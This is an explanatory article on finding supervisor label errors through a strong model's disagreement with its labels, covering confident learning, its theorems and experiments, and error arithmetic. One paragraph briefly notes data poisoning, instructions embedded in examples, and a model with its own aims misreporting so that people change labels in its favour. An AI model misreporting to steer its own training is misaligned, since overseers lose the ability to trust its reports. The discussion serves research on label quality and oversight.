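# Using a strong model's disagreement with its labels to find supervisor errors

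## What it means for a model to disagree with its labels

Supervised learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called labels. The labels come from a supervisor, which may be a person, a crowd of paid annotators or a smaller model, and supervisors make mistakes. A capable model trained on these labels will sometimes give high probability to an answer that differs from the label. Researchers have used such disagreements to clean datasets since the 1970s, at first with simple statistical classifiers and now also with large language models, which can answer some questions better than their supervisors. Either a wrong label or a model error can cause a disagreement, so the method depends on telling the two apart.

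### A wrong label and what it teaches

Suppose a trivia dataset asks which planet has the shortest day and offers Mercury, Venus, Jupiter and Saturn. The answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours. The annotator, thinking of the shortest year, marks Mercury. Before any training on this dataset, a large language model gives Jupiter a probability of 0.90 and Mercury 0.04.

Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which for a question like this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled answer. The model gives Mercury a probability of 0.04, so the wrong label produces a loss of −ln 0.04, about 3.2. It gives Jupiter 0.90, so the right label would produce a loss of about 0.1. The push on each answer's score equals the target (1 for the labelled answer, 0 for the rest) minus the current probability. The wrong label pushes Mercury up by 0.96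 and Jupiter down by 0.90, while the right label would push Jupiter up by only 0.10. On questions the model can already answer, a wrong label changes the model far more than a right one.

The model can lower this loss without losing what it has learned about Jupiter, because only the answer it gives has to change. Training then rewards it for asserting something it otherwise represents as false. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) separates honesty, reporting what the model believes, from truthfulness, reporting what is true. Training on the Mercury label works against both. If the model had already believed the answer was Mercury, the same label would have worked against truthfulness only.

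A single slip by the annotator teaches the model little more than one odd fact, but an annotator who reads "day" as "year" in every question about planets teaches it a rule that it can apply to questions outside the dataset. At the extreme, the model becomes what AI alignment theorists call a human simulator, which predicts what the supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues found partial imitation when they trained models of the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller models. The students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors agreed with the truth, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes.

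The strong model is trained on labels from a less capable supervisor. A given label is the label in the dataset, right or wrong, and a label error is a given label that differs from the correct answer. A systematic error is a label error that the supervisor repeats on similar examples, so that a model can learn it as a rule. Flagging a label means marking it as probably wrong. A method's precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong labels that it flags. If a dataset of 10,000 labels contains 500 errors, and a method flags 400 labels of which 300 are wrong, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

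### Signals that contradict a label

A model disagrees with a label most plainly when it confidently predicts a different answer. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), a method for estimating which labels in a dataset are wrong, uses the probability that a model assigns to the given label, known as self-confidence. In the example, it is 0.04. The training loss on a single label is the same number on another scale, but tracking it over training adds information, because a model tends to learn labels that fit the general pattern early and unusual ones late. A loss that stays high for many passes over the data therefore suggests that the label may be wrong.

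A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Its prediction can contradict a label even after the model has learned to repeat that label. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak supervisors' labels, then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the models' final activations. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier trained on the original models' activations, and it was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned models' own answers. The fine-tuned models therefore contained better information about the correct answers than their outputs showed. But training the probe required correct labels, which someone looking for label errors doesn't have.

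Signals from the output also fade once the model has fitted the label. After enough training on the trivia set, the model answers Mercury and the loss is close to zero. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this effect on a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs in which human annotators had got 40% of the labels wrong. After 40 passes over the data, their two image classifiers predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels. Comparing prediction with label then flagged 1% of the errors for one classifier and none for the other, although the loss had clearly separated the wrong labels after two passes. The remedy is an out-of-sample prediction, made on an example whose label the model did not see in training. An alternative is the paper's own test, which uses which parameters an example would change instead of how strongly it would change them.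 This test still flagged 61–72% of the errors in the fitted models, with a precision of 97–98%.

The usual way to get out-of-sample predictions is to cross-validate by splitting the data into, say, four parts, training on three, predicting the fourth, and rotating until every example has a prediction. Prompting a strong language model before any training on the dataset takes less compute, but it works only if the dataset was not in the model's pretraining data.

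Researchers used classifiers to check labels long before language models. In 1972 Wilson kept only the examples whose labels matched the vote of their three nearest neighbours, and in 1976 Tomek repeated the procedure with growing numbers of neighbours. In 1996 Guyon, Matic and Vapnik measured how untypical each example was and showed the untypical ones to a human expert. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) developed a more general filter. It cross-validates three different kinds of classifier and discards an example when a majority of them, or in a stricter version all of them, contradict its label. Brodley and Friedl had been classifying land cover from satellite data, where three existing world maps agreed on only about 20% of the land surface. When they deliberately swapped 20% of the labels between easily confused types of land cover,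 the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 87.3% to 76.5%, but with the majority filter it was 85.0%.

Brodley and Friedl also saw that cross-validation can miss systematic errors. If one mechanism labelled all the data, every part contains the same errors, and a classifier may score well on the held-out part because it has learned them. In the trivia set, a model that learned about planets only from the other three quarters would also predict Mercury on the held-out quarter, agreeing with the wrong label. A model needs knowledge from outside the dataset to contradict a systematic error, which gives a strong pretrained model an advantage over the classifiers of 1999.

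### Four readings of a disagreement

A disagreement can mean that the label is wrong, that the model is wrong, that the question has no single answer, or that somebody has manipulated the model's answer. The probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. If a model assigns 0.90 to Mercury when the correct label is Jupiter, the numbers are the same as in the example above, with the names swapped.

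How easily a model's disagreement exposes a wrong label depends on the source of the error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats the label an annotator gives on one occasion as the true label plus three error terms, one for the difficulty of the item, one for the annotator's stable tendencies, and one for passing circumstances such as fatigue. In the paper's illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The same annotator accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is on one occasion and rejects it on the next. The error about Venus follows no pattern, so a model has trouble learning it and it stands out. The medical error can recur systematically across a whole topic.

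How often a model is right when it disagrees with a label depends on the model and the material. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 items from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That ratio does not carry over to a single model's disagreement with a label, because a dispute involving a dozen strong models is a far more selective signal.

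When a model disagrees with a label, the model is most likely to be wrong if the example is an exception to a general rule. A classifier that has learned the rule will disagree with a correct label that breaks it, just as it would with a mistaken label. Brodley and Friedl regarded telling the two apart as a key unsolved question. They add that a classifier may be the wrong kind for the problem, and that one trained on noisy data learns some of the noise it is supposed to detect.

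Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer depends on where one starts measuring, so a model that answers Amazon when the label is Nile has not found an error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied such cases in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it no longer stood by any of their reasons for it. After this check, the items still had 1.50 valid labels on average. The items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary data should show less variation.

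Detectors that tracked the training of a small language model did poorly on items with several valid answers. Of the 100 labels that the best detector ranked as most suspicious, about 24 were errors, compared with 15 expected in a random sample. Roughly half were valid labels on items with several valid answers. GPT-4 found 46 errors by the same measure, almost as many as the best method based on human judgments, but it also read the annotators' reasons, which the small model did not see.

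In manipulation, unlike ordinary model error, the mistakes fall where somebody wants them. An attacker who can insert text into a model's training data may teach it a false answer to chosen questions, and an example can contain an instruction that a language model follows. A model that acquired its own aims in training could also, in principle, misreport so that people change labels in its favour. Out-of-sample prediction does not protect against manipulation, because the false answer does not come from the label being tested.

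### Three responses and their costs

Someone who flags a label can replace it with the model's answer, drop the example or give it less weight in training, or ask an expert. If the label was right, replacing it can add an error to the training data, dropping or down-weighting the example can lose useful signal, and asking an expert takes up the expert's time.

Relabelling recovers the most when the model is right. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, on which standard systems had scored between 79% and 83% for a decade. It relabelled the training corpus with a frontier model and retrained three of these systems, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. This is a net gain, so many correct labels may still have become wrong. Because a model tends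 to repeat its mistakes, the errors it introduces are likely to be systematic. Even when the model correctly flags a wrong label, its replacement may also be wrong. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the class proposed for a wrong label was the true one in 39–93% of cases, depending on the setting, with a median of 73%. It is therefore worth keeping the old labels.

Discarding a correctly labeled example loses one piece of data but adds no false label. Brodley and Friedl's filters discarded many such examples. On the land-cover data, with about 106 corrupted labels among 3,063, the majority filter discarded 569 examples and caught 101 of the errors, a precision of 18%. The stricter filter discarded 266 and caught 92. The true precisions are probably higher, because the original maps contained errors that nobody had counted. Accuracy still rose by about three points with either filter,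 and Brodley and Friedl concluded that when data are plentiful, keeping bad examples does more harm than losing good ones.

The loss is much more serious when it falls on one kind of example. On a dataset that graded the severity of bush fires in Australia, the majority filter removed all but about 49 of the roughly 970 days with a fire from the training data. A decision tree's accuracy still rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, but about 70% of the days had no fire, so always predicting "no fire" would have scored about as well. Giving flagged examples less weight instead of removing them reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

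When the model is wrong, sending the label to an expert does the least harm, because a competent expert will keep the correct label and only time is lost. That time adds up, though. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the second round of judgments took each of the four annotators about 15 hours, or about seven minutes per item, even though the sentences required no special knowledge.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) audits the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. An automated screen flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of these to be flawed, while five experienced developers, working separately, judged 249 to be flawed. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

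## Confident learning: estimating which labels are wrong

Using disagreements to find wrong labels requires deciding how strong a disagreement must be to count. A probability of 0.6 on a different answer means a lot if the model is rarely confident, but little if it gives 0.99 to almost everything. Confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues, sets a separate threshold for each class using the model's average probabilities. It doesn't need any labels known to be right. For each pair of classes, it estimates how many examples of one are mislabeled as the other, and it lists the suspect examples. The paper circulated from 2019 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, with an open-source Python package called cleanlab.

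### The procedure, step by step

The method takes the given labels and a table of predicted probabilities with one row per example and one column per class. The probabilities can come from any classifier that outputs a score for each class, but they must be out-of-sample, so Northcutt and colleagues usually obtain them by four-fold cross-validation. Li and colleagues estimate that the four extra trainings take about 100 times as much computation as their gradient-based test, which also flags errors more precisely. Other detectors often skip cross-validation. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that most methods other than confident learning do better with predictions recorded while a single model trains on all the data.

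Suppose annotators have marked eight statements as true or false, and cross-validation has produced the probabilities below.

| Item | Given label | p(true) | p(false) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.9 | 0.1 | true |
| B | true | 0.8 | 0.2 | true |
| C | true | 0.7 | 0.3 | true |
| D | true | 0.1 | 0.9 | false |
| E | false | 0.1 | 0.9 | false |
| F | false | 0.1 | 0.9 | false |
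| G | false | 0.4 | 0.6 | not counted |
| H | false | 0.8 | 0.2 | true |

**Thresholds.** The threshold for a class is the mean self-confidence of the examples with that label. For "true" it is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.625, and for "false" it is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65. Wrong labels lower these averages. Without item D, the threshold for "true" would be 0.8, and item C would no longer reach it.

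The next step is to build a table of counts called the **confident joint**. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the number of examples labelled *i* whose probability for class *j* reaches the threshold for *j*. Diagonal cells count labels that look right, and the other cells count labels that look wrong. Of the items labelled "true", A, B and C reach the threshold for "true" and D reaches the one for "false", so the first row is [3, 1]. Of the items labelled "false", H reaches the threshold for "true" and E and F reach the one for "false", so the second row is [1, 2]. The method leaves out item G, which reaches neither threshold, since 0.6 is below 0.65 and 0.4 is below 0.625. An example that fits none of the classes, such as a photograph of a chair in a dataset of animals, should also drop out if the model spreads its probability evenly.

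An example can reach several thresholds at once when the thresholds are low. With thresholds of 0.45 for "true" and 0.40 for "false", a statement with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would reach both. The method then counts the example under its most probable class. In the paper's formula, the search for that class is restricted to classes whose thresholds the example has reached, while in its pseudocode the search covers all classes, so the two can give different answers when there are three or more classes. No tie can occur in the eight-item example, because the thresholds add up to more than 1.

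**Rescaling.** The counts cover only seven of the eight items. The method multiplies each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. The first row already adds up to 4, and the second becomes [1.33, 2.67]. Dividing by 8 gives the estimated joint distribution of given and true labels:

| | Truly true | Truly false |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "true" | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Labelled "false" | 16.7% | 33.3% |

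The off-diagonal cells add up to about 29%, the estimated share of wrong labels. The table can also be used to estimate error rates by class. For example, an estimated 54.2% of the statements are true, and annotators marked 31% of these (16.7 / 54.2) as false. Rescaling treats item G like the other items labelled "false", one in three of which looked wrong. If G's label is right and the model is right about D and H, the actual error rate is 25%.

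**Pruning.** Northcutt and colleagues compare five rules for choosing which examples to remove. The simplest ignores the thresholds and removes every example whose most probable class differs from its label. Their default removes the examples counted off the diagonal, here D and H. Two others start from the estimated joint distribution. Pruning by class takes the estimated number of errors for each label and removes that many examples, lowest self-confidence first. Pruning by noise rate does this for each pair of classes, starting with the examples whose probability for the other class most exceeds that for the label. In an example from MIT's lecture page *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, an estimated ten of 100 animal photographs show foxes but are labelled "dog", so the ten "dog" images with the highest probability of "fox" are the suspects. The fifth rule removes only examples selected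 by both pruning by class and pruning by noise rate. With two classes, those two rules rank examples identically, and here both select D and H, once the 1.33 errors estimated among the "false" labels are rounded to one.

**Class weights.** Pruning shrinks some classes more than others, so the method weights the remaining examples of each class in the final training. The weight is the estimated share of the data that truly belongs to the class, divided by the estimated share that truly belongs to it and also has the right label. For "true" this is 54.2 / 37.5, or 1.44, and for "false" it is 45.8 / 33.3, or 1.375. If annotators mislabelled many members of a class, its remaining examples count for more. The method does not relabel the removed examples or use them in the final training.

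### Why each class has its own threshold

The obvious alternative, flagging a label whenever another class is more probable, works badly when the model leans toward one class. Suppose the model gives true statements a p(true) of 0.95 and false ones 0.55, so it always predicts "true". Annotators have labelled ten statements "true" and ten "false", with one mistake in each group.

Flagging every label that differs from the model's most probable class would flag all ten "false" labels, nine of them correct, and would miss the mistake among the "true" labels. Confident learning uses class thresholds, which are (9 × 0.95 + 0.55) / 10 = 0.91 for "true" and (9 × 0.45 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.41 for "false". The false statement labeled "true" has a p(false) of 0.45, above the threshold for "false", and a p(true) of 0.55, well below the threshold for "true". Confident learning therefore counts the statement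 as false and flags its label. It also flags the other mistake, and it flags none of the correct labels.

The method compares an example with others that have the same label, so a high probability is weaker evidence where high probabilities are normal. This also helps with rare classes, to which models often assign low probabilities. However, it leaves examples like G out of the count. Users can set a stricter threshold by replacing the mean with, for instance, the 90th percentile. Northcutt and colleagues mention this option but leave it to future work because their proofs use the mean.

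### When the method finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning puts every example in the right cell of the table, so it flags every wrong label and no correct ones. The simplest version of the theorem has three conditions.

1. Every example has one true class, and the chance that an annotator gives it a particular label depends only on that class.
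2. The model's probabilities equal those chances exactly. If annotators mark 80% of true statements and 30% of false statements as "true", the model gives every true statement a p(true) of 0.8 and every false one 0.3.
3. Members of a class receive their own label more often than they receive any other, and more often than members of other classes receive it.

The second condition concerns the *given* label, so the model only has to predict what annotators write for each class, not the true label.

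The proof starts from the threshold. In the example, with equal numbers of true and false statements, 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73% of the statements labelled "true" are true, so the threshold for "true" is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.66. In general, the threshold for a class is a weighted average of the rates at which members of each class receive that class's label. By the third condition, members of the class itself have the highest rate. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so every example reaches the threshold of its true class.

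If an example also reaches the threshold of another class, the tie rule picks the most probable label, which is the true class by the third condition. Every example therefore lands in the correct cell, so rescaling changes nothing and the estimated joint distribution is exact.

No real model meets the second condition, and two further results relax it. The first lets the model multiply all its probabilities for a class by one constant and add another. The threshold is an average of those probabilities, so it changes in the same way, and every comparison with it has the same result as before. The paper allows any multiplier, but the step that cancels it is valid only if it is positive. The same change can alter which class is most probable, as the model that always prefers "true" illustrates.

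The second result, the paper's main theorem, allows a different error in every probability, provided the errors are small enough that each probability stays on the same side of its threshold after an adjustment for the average error in that class. In Northcutt and colleagues' example, an annotator has labelled a dog "fox". The ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the method still counts the animal as a dog if the model's probability is 0.1 too low, but not if it is 0.2 too low. Both results assume that no ties occur. The main theorem also assumes a large dataset in which the errors among examples with a given label have the same average as the errors in the whole dataset.

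The theorem is therefore weaker than "exactly finds label errors" suggests. It shows that predicted probabilities only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold, which is useful because neural networks are often badly calibrated. But it gives no reason to expect that a model trained on wrong labels will meet this condition. According to *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), corrupted training labels worsen calibration, which skews the estimated joint distribution.

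### Errors that depend on more than the true class

Factual labels are most likely to violate the first condition, class-conditional noise. Under this condition, a table of rates, one for each pair of classes, describes all of an annotator's mistakes. Yes/no labels need only two rates, the rate at which positives become negatives and the rate at which negatives become positives (*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, 2026). The usual alternative is instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error also depends on the individual example.

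Northcutt and colleagues defend the assumption of class-dependent noise by noting that people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. This fits many image datasets, where the main source of error is similar-looking classes. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It gives crowdsourced image labels as the typical case of class-dependent noise, and medical image diagnosis as the typical case of instance-dependent noise, since diagnostic accuracy depends on the quality and difficulty of the image.

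For factual statements the assumption is much less plausible. It implies that annotators are as likely to reject "Paris is the capital of France" as "vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures". Some errors do behave this way, such as slips of the mouse and lapses of attention that strike regardless of content. The following kinds do not:

- Popular misconceptions, which affect particular claims and which many annotators share.
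- Gaps in an annotator's knowledge, which affect a whole topic.
- Misreadings of a recurring phrase, such as "day" for "year" in questions about planets.
- Errors on hard questions, which a weaker model makes far more often than on easy ones.
- Answers that were right when somebody wrote the key and have since gone out of date.

Confident learning can find random label errors but miss systematic ones, even when the class-conditional error rates are identical. Consider two datasets, each with 1,000 true statements, 50 of which are labeled "false". In the first, the 50 are a random selection. A model can learn only the general 5% error rate from them, so it gives each a p(false) of about 0.05, and the method flags them. In the second, all 50 are about vitamins, and the annotator rejects every claim about vitamins. A model that has learned this pattern gives each of the 50 a p(false) close to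 1. The wrong labels then have self-confidence as high as the right ones, so the method flags none of them.

If the annotator rejects only 60% of true claims about vitamins, the model learns a p(false) of about 0.6 for all of them. If the method's threshold for "false" is lower than that, it counts all of these claims as false and flags the 40% that the annotator labeled correctly.

Cross-validation doesn't help against such patterns, as Brodley and Friedl noted. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, reports that a model trained on frequent systematic errors gave the wrong labels high confidence, so the auditors turned to human review. Confident learning also struggles with errors that depend on fine distinctions of meaning or knowledge of the world, according to *Adjudicator* (2025).

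Labels from a weaker model probably violate the assumption too. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared noise generated with a language model to class-dependent noise by corrupting the same data ten times with each. The class-dependent noise spread errors evenly across the examples in a class, while the language model's noise repeatedly mislabeled the same examples. Classifiers trained on the data were less certain about the examples mislabeled most often.

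Most research has nevertheless tested detectors on random or class-conditional errors. Chew and colleagues attribute this to limited knowledge of how real annotation errors arise. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes such artificial noise as insufficient to capture human mistakes, which can depend on an example's features.

Multiple-choice questions pose a further problem because their classes are just the letters A to D. The rate at which annotators mark B when the answer is A has no particular meaning, unless the answer key is shifted by one line. Class thresholds still correct for a model that favours one letter, but the table of counts is of little use for understanding the errors.

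The assumption matters only because the model learns from the labels it is supposed to check. A model that gave probability 1 to the right answer and 0 to the rest would find every error, however the errors were distributed. The threshold for each class would equal the share of its labels that are correct. If at least one label in each class is correct, every threshold is above 0, and only the right answer reaches its threshold. A strong pretrained model comes closer to this, except where its pretraining data contains the same misconceptions as the labels.

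### The original experiments

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained from scratch, before large language models became common tools for checking labels. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that 20%, 40% or 70% were wrong. They drew the error rates for each pair of classes at random and varied the share of pairs with no errors from 0 to 60%. They computed the probabilities with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using four-fold cross-validation. After removing the flagged images, they trained the same kind of network again and measured its accuracy on clean test images. They repeated each run ten times.

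The table compares the default rule with flagging by the most probable class. The ranges cover different numbers of error-free pairs.

| Wrong labels | Rule | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Most probable class | 56–58% | 97–98% | 89.4–90.2% |
| 20% | Class thresholds | 67–70% | 86–88% | 90.9–91.3% |
| 40% | Most probable class | 70–74% | 90–97% | 83.2–84.2% |
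| 40% | Class thresholds | 77–78% | 84–91% | 86.6–86.9% |

Without cleaning, the network reached 78–79% accuracy with 20% wrong labels and 57–61% with 40%. Most of the gain therefore came from removing suspect images by either rule. The thresholds added one to four points by flagging fewer images, with higher precision and lower recall, as Northcutt and colleagues report in the published version. Even so, with 20% wrong labels, about three in ten flagged labels were right. INCV, the best of the seven competing methods, also uses cross-validation and reached 88–90% with 20% wrong labels and 74–85% with 40%.

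With 70% wrong labels, the default rule reached only 32–42% accuracy, compared with 27–30% without cleaning. At that noise level, examples of a class may receive some wrong label more often than the correct one, and then the theorem no longer applies.

The estimated joint distributions were also close to the true ones at the two lower noise levels. The typical error was 0.004 per cell, although the average cell in a ten-by-ten table is only 0.01. In the paper's printed matrix, for 40% wrong labels, the worst cell had a true value of 4.0% and an estimate of 1.3%. More importantly, the experimenters generated the errors from a table of class rates, so the noise met the method's main assumption, that it is class-conditional. The experiment shows that the method works under that assumption, but it did not test other kinds of noise.

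ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, allowed a test on natural errors, but nobody had a full set of correct labels for it. The researchers therefore checked a random sample of 500 flagged images by hand. They judged 58% to be genuine issues and the other 42% to be false alarms. The 58% includes images showing several objects and classes that overlap, so the share of plain label errors must be lower, but they did not report it separately.

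The table of counts helped find faults in the list of classes. Its largest off-diagonal entry was 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method counted as "missile", and the second largest was 539 labelled "tub" that it counted as "bathtub". It also showed that two separate classes were called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. Relabelling individual images could not fix these faults, because they were in the class definitions.

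Retraining on the cleaned ImageNet brought modest gains. Northcutt and colleagues removed between 20% and 100% of the flagged images and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network, five times for each fraction removed. Its accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than after removing the same number of images at random. For the duplicated "maillot" class, the advantage reached 16.8 points. According to MIT, accuracy was higher than with all the images only when fewer than about 100,000 were removed. The validation images kept their original labels, so the measured gains may miss some of the benefit.

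A further test used Amazon product reviews, with the star rating as the label and a simple word-based classifier as the model. At most an estimated 4% of the ratings are wrong, so the experimenters raised the share to about 24% by mixing 244,000 reviews that all five pruning rules had flagged with 766,000 others. After 50 passes of training, accuracy was 84.4% without cleaning and about 90% with it. The comparison favours the method because the same method selected the errors and then removed them. It also wrongly flagged sarcastic reviews, such as a one-star rating for "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because the classifier treated their words literally.

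## When a disagreement counts against the label: the arithmetic and the theorems

The share of disagreements in which the label is wrong depends on how often the supervisor errs, how often the model errs, and how often both err on the same example. The calculation is simplest for yes/no labels, because when the model and the label disagree, exactly one of them is right.

### Bayes' rule for a yes/no label

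Let e be the supervisor's error rate and m the model's. Suppose the errors are independent, so that the model errs equally often on wrongly and correctly labelled examples. The label is then wrong and the model right with probability e(1 − m), while the label is right and the model wrong with probability m(1 − e). Bayes' rule divides the probability of a label error that the model contradicts by the probability of any disagreement:

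P(label wrong, given a disagreement) = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)]

If the supervisor's error rate e is 10% and the model's error rate m is 5%, then 1,000 of every 10,000 labels are wrong. The model disagrees with 950 of these and repeats the other 50 mistakes. It also disagrees with 450 of the 9,000 correct labels. Of the 1,400 disagreements, 950 are label errors, so the precision is 68%. Although the model is right 95% of the time, almost a third of its disagreements fall on correct labels, because correct labels are nine times as common as wrong ones.

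Flipping all 1,400 labels leaves 500 wrong, the 50 shared mistakes and the 450 that the model introduced. These are the model's own errors, since every label now equals the model's answer. Dropping the 1,400 examples leaves 50 wrong labels among 8,600. Having an expert who makes no mistakes relabel them also leaves 50 wrong labels, but keeps all 10,000 examples.

Rare label errors are much harder to find. With e = 2% and m = 10%, the model contradicts 180 of the 200 wrong labels and 980 of the 9,800 right ones, so precision falls to 16%. Flipping the contradicted labels would raise the number of wrong labels from 200 to 1,000. An expert would review more than six labels for each error found, compared with about one and a half before. Part of the fall comes from the weaker model, but even with m = 5%, precision would be only 28%.

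When the model disagrees with a label, the odds that the label is wrong are e/(1 − e) times (1 − m)/m, where e is the supervisor's error rate and m is the model's. The first factor is 1 to 9 for a supervisor who errs on 10% of examples and 1 to 49 for one who errs on 2%. For a model with a 5% error rate, the second factor is 19 in either case.

A calibrated probability can replace the model's average error rate. If the model gives the answer opposite to the label a probability q, the second factor becomes q/(1 − q). With e = 10% and q = 0.9, the odds are even, so the label is as likely to be right as wrong. The label is more likely wrong than right only when q is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, 1 − e, which is 0.98 when e is 2%. This holds if the supervisor errs equally often on true and false statements, and if whatever makes an example hard for the model does not affect the supervisor's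 accuracy.

### The break-even rule for relabelling

If someone flips F yes/no labels and a share p of them were wrong, the flips remove pF errors and add (1 − p)F. The net reduction in errors is (2p − 1)F, which is positive only if p, the precision of the flips, exceeds one half. Since the model's errors tend to be systematic, a threshold higher than one half is sensible.

If the flagged set contains every disagreement, precision exceeds one half exactly when the model makes fewer errors than the supervisor. This holds whether or not their errors are independent, because examples that both get wrong are never disagreements. A smaller flagged set can have higher precision. In the example with rare errors, the model makes five times as many mistakes as the supervisor. Suppose it is highly confident on 120 of the 180 wrong labels it contradicts and on only 49 of the 980 correct labels it contradicts.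 Flagging only these 169 labels gives a precision of 71%, and flipping them reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to 129.

With more than two possible answers, the model and the label can both be wrong, so relabelling needs higher precision to help. If the model's replacement is correct for a share r of the wrong labels it flags, relabelling helps when rp exceeds 1 − p, or when the precision p is greater than 1/(1 + r). Li and colleagues found a median r of 73%, which gives a break-even precision of 58%. Their lowest r, 39%, gives a break-even precision of 72%.

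### Errors that the model and the supervisor share

It is generous to assume that the model's errors are independent of the supervisor's, since the model may have learned the supervisor's mistakes or been trained on text containing the same misconceptions. Suppose that the supervisor again mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and that the model repeats 80% of these mistakes and is wrong on 5% of the correctly labelled examples. The model then contradicts 200 wrong labels and 450 right ones, a precision of 31%. Flipping every label it contradicts raises the number of wrong labels from 1,000 to 1,250.

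| Example | Wrong labels at the start | Disagreements | Precision | Wrong after flipping | Wrong after dropping | Wrong after expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (e = 10%, m = 5%) | 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% | 500 | 50 of 8,600 | 50 |
| Shared errors (80% repeated) | 1,000 | 650 | 31% | 1,250 | 800 of 9,350 | 800 |
| Rare errors (e = 2%, m = 10%) | 200 | 1,160 | 16% | 1,000 | 20 of 8,840 | 20 |

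Expert review leaves 800 wrong labels in the example with shared errors, because the expert never sees a label that the model agrees with.

The low precision in that example comes from the model's overall error rate, which has risen to 12.5%. If both error rates stay fixed, shared errors raise precision but lower recall. Suppose the supervisor makes 1,000 errors, the model makes 500, and 400 of these fall on the same examples. The disagreements then include 600 label errors and 100 model errors, so precision is 86%, higher than with independent errors, but recall falls from 95% to 60%. Someone who checks only the flagged labels would see the 86% precision but no sign of the 400 remaining errors. Finding those requires checking a random sample of the labels that the model agrees with.

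Errors also overlap when some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half of the 10,000 examples are easy, with error rates of 2% for the supervisor and 1% for the model, and half are hard, with rates of 18% and 9%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, and the errors are independent within each half, but both are wrong on 82 examples instead of 50.

### What dropping does to hard examples

Dropping flagged examples lowers the share of wrong labels whenever precision exceeds the supervisor's error rate. This condition is easy to meet, and all three examples in the table meet it. The drawback is that dropping can remove mostly hard examples. In the example with easy and hard halves, dropping every disagreement removes 3% of the easy examples and 24% of the hard ones. The hard half loses 819 wrong labels and 369 right ones.

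Those 369 labels are correct answers to hard questions that the model got wrong, so they are some of the most useful training examples. With yes/no labels, dropping every disagreement removes every correct label that contradicts the model. The hard examples that remain have 3,731 correct labels that the model already predicted and 81 wrong labels that match its mistakes. If the same model is then trained on this data, no label corrects any of its answers on these examples, and the wrong ones reinforce its mistakes.

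### Why a student can beat its teacher

The calculations so far take the model's error rate as given. In weak-to-strong training, where a strong student learns from the labels of a weaker teacher, nobody may know that rate, and several theorems try to infer the student's advantage from the disagreement itself. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

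student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the errors are average squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. The student therefore beats its teacher by at least the size of their disagreement. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The labels are numbers, and the student trains on squared error.
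2. The student keeps its internal representation fixed and learns only a final function on top of it, chosen from a convex set. This means that the average of any two available functions is also available, as with linear functions.
3. The set contains a function that gives the true answers.
4. The student finds the function that fits the teacher's labels best over the whole distribution of data.

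There is no condition on the teacher. The proof writes T for the teacher's label, S for the student's prediction and Y for the truth, and expands the teacher's error:

average (T − Y)² = average (S − Y)² + average (T − S)² + 2 × average (Y − S)(S − T)

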